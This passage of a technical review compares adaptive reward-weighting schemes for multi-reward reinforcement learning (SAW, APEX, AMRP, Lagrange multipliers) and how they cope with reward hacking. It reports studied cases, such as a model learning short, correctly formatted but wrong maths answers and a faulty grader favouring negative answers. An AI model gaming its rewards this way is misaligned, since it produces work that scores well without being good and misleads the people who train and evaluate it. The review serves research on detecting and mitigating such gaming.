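He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a much cheaper signal. For every batch they calculate each reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean, and make the weights proportional to it:

wᵢ = (sdᵢ / meanᵢ) / (sum of sd / mean over all rewards)

The idea is that once nearly every answer earns a reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise, so the model can learn more from rewards that still vary. With GRPO the weights multiply the rewards, and with GDPO they multiply the standardised scores.

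For a yes-or-no reward that answers earn with probability p, the ratio is √((1 − p)/p). The ratio is 3 for a reward earned 10% of the time and 0.33 for one earned 90% of the time, so the rarer reward gets nine times the weight. The extra weight helps when the rare reward is for correct answers and the common one is for format, but it is harmful when the rare reward is one that the model has not yet learned to exploit.

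Li and colleagues' experiment with a grader that rewarded negative answers shows how large the effect could be. Before training, their smaller model gave negative answers 0.7% of the time and correct ones about 6% of the time. The ratios are 11.9 and 4.0, so SAW would start by putting three quarters of the weight on the faulty reward. Once 99% of answers were negative and only 4% correct, 98% of the weight would have shifted to correctness, but by then the model would be writing few correct answers to learn from. He and colleagues did not test a faulty reward, so it is unknown whether a model would recover.

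The ratio also depends on where a scale starts. Recording a yes-or-no reward as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 doesn't change the ranking, but for a 10% success rate it lowers the ratio from 3 to 0.27. SAW therefore subtracts the lowest possible score before computing the ratio. He et al. acknowledge that this is harder for learned reward models, whose lowest score may be unknown.

They tested SAW on the same kind of tool-use training as Liu and colleagues. SAW raised overall accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 0.08 and 1.04 percentage points. They repeated the evaluation four times but do not report repeated training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas Lu and colleagues' gradient rule added 159% to 189%.

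In this test, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising. SAW then moved weight from correctness to format. This did not reduce the final accuracy, but it shows that the formula does not account for which reward matters more. A developer can include that information by multiplying fixed priorities into the formula.

The second test was summarising Reddit posts. A language model scored each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness, and SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same model used the same scoring guide in training and in the final evaluation, so the higher scores could reflect a closer fit to that model's scoring rather than better summaries.

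### Priorities for an image generator

*APEX* (2026) combines several signals to train Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turns written prompts into pictures. Its four rewards measure whether a program can read the text in a picture, how well people are likely to like the picture, whether it has visible defects, and how attractive it is. Like GDPO, it standardises each reward within the group and the weighted sum afterwards. At each step it gives every reward a priority and turns the priorities into weights:

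priority = gradient share × conflict factor × need factor

weight = e^priority / (sum of e^priority over all rewards)

A reward's gradient share is the length of its gradient divided by the summed lengths of all four rewards' gradients. The conflict factor is 1 if the gradient opposes none of the others and falls towards 0 as opposition grows. The need factor rises from 1 towards 2 as the reward's average falls further below an estimate of the best achievable score.

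With the default settings, the weights may not move far from 25% each. For example, if one reward has a gradient share of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, with no conflicts and a need factor of 1.2 for all, the first gets a weight of 30% and the others 23% each. Much of the improvement over fixed weights may therefore come from the separate standardisation, which the main comparisons do not test with fixed weights.

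| Model | Readable text | Predicted preference | Freedom from defects | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Trained on readable text only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| *APEX* | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

*APEX* did better than fixed weights on three measures but worse on readable text. The paper also reports 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights. Hypervolume here is the product of the four improvements, so it is much higher when they are balanced. Attractiveness improved by 0.53 instead of 0.12, which alone accounts for a factor of more than four.

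The conflict factor can't reliably identify which reward is being gamed, though it looks like the most promising way to catch gaming, since gaming one measure often harms another. When there are only two rewards, both get the same penalty, so the factor can't show which has gone wrong. With four, if three faulty measures favoured garish pictures and one sound measure opposed them, the sound one would get the largest penalty. The final scores can't identify the faulty measures either, because they come from a single training run and use the same four measures as the reward. The paper also compares sample pictures but reports no human ratings of them.

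### Tests with known shortcuts

Two studies compare adaptive weights with fixed ones where a model has an obvious shortcut, and they reach opposite results.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a limited length. When the three rewards had equal, fixed weights, the model learned to give short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. Between steps 35 and 40, its total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%.

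Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), calculates a score for each reward and makes the weights proportional to the scores:

score = shortfall × volatility × stagnation

The shortfall term is large when a reward's running average is below the mean of all the rewards' running averages. The volatility term is 1 plus SAW's ratio of standard deviation to mean. The stagnation term is large when the reward's running average has stopped rising. By default, the weights change at every step. If 30% of answers earn the correctness reward and 90% earn each of the others, and these rates have not changed recently, AMRP gives correctness a weight of 2.6 and the others 0.2 each.

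The table shows average results over three sets of test problems. The two middle rules come from earlier work and each use a single signal.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5% | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Higher for rewards that are improving fastest | 51.2% | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Higher for rewards with low scores | 43.5% | 97.0 | 96.9 |
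| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP reduced the shortcut and was the only rule that beat the original model on accuracy. However, it ranked below fixed weights on the average of the three scores. The training algorithm also affected accuracy. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, so most of the drop in accuracy was specific to GRPO. AMRP raised these figures to 57.2% and 57.8%.

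Li and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They tested the Lagrange multiplier and MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately but omits GDPO's last step. The table shows the share of problems solved in four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
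| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Separate standardisation | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

Neither method did noticeably better than fixed weights. By contrast, *MO-GRPO* (2025), which proposed standardising each reward separately, reports that this worked in translation, where GRPO had improved readability but neglected how well the translations matched the original. In that case the neglected reward varied less than the other, and standardising removes that imbalance.

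The starting models and token limits may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved more than half of the test problems and had up to 3,000 tokens for an answer. Li and colleagues' models seldom solved theirs and had only 512 tokens. As a result, many groups contained no correct answer to reinforce. The timing of weight changes may also matter, because AMRP adds weight to correctness as soon as correctness lags, whereas the multiplier does so only after the side behaviour has passed its target.

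Yuan and colleagues' rewards were also all accurate, and the lagging reward was the one that mattered. If the lagging reward were faulty, AMRP would push the model towards it. At the start of the negative-answer experiment, AMRP's formula would give the faulty reward about 76% of the weight, almost the same as SAW. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not validate the rewards themselves".

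There is therefore little direct evidence. For faulty rewards, it consists of Li and colleagues' tests of one adaptive rule, using a fault they introduced on purpose. SAW, APEX, Lu and colleagues' rules and the rule in *JudgePanel* (2026) have not been tested this way. The *JudgePanel* rule sets each weight by the gap between a reward's average and a target. It would lower the weight on a gamed reward once that reward reached its target, but it would do the same if the model reached the target without gaming.

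### Adjusting rewards with outside information

All these formulas use the averages, spreads and gradients of the rewards. A success rate that climbs from 1% to 99% produces the same statistics whether the model has learned a skill or found a loophole. A method needs some other source of information to tell the two apart.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to set the limit for a Lagrange multiplier, using a "gold" model, a more trusted judge that takes too many resources to use throughout training. Researchers first train trial models to maximise the reward and plot their rewards against the gold model's scores. The plot shows the point past which a higher reward no longer means better answers, and the multiplier then holds the reward near that point. Li and colleagues adapted their multiplier from the same line of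 work. The limit depends on the trial runs, so a new exploit below that limit would go unnoticed.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses the trusted measure, the gold reward, to choose the weights directly. The method combines models when they generate an answer, without retraining them, and picks the weights that score best on a small sample of answers rated by the gold reward. If a reward model's high scores no longer go with high gold ratings, its best weight falls. The sample has to include answers that exploit the reward model's flaw, or the weights won't reflect it.

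Another option is to have a second language model check the answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), this second model periodically examines the answers and their scores during training, looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a similar check might have detected that nearly every answer was negative, a pattern that average rewards would not explain. It would still miss any reward hacking that the second model misclassified as good work.
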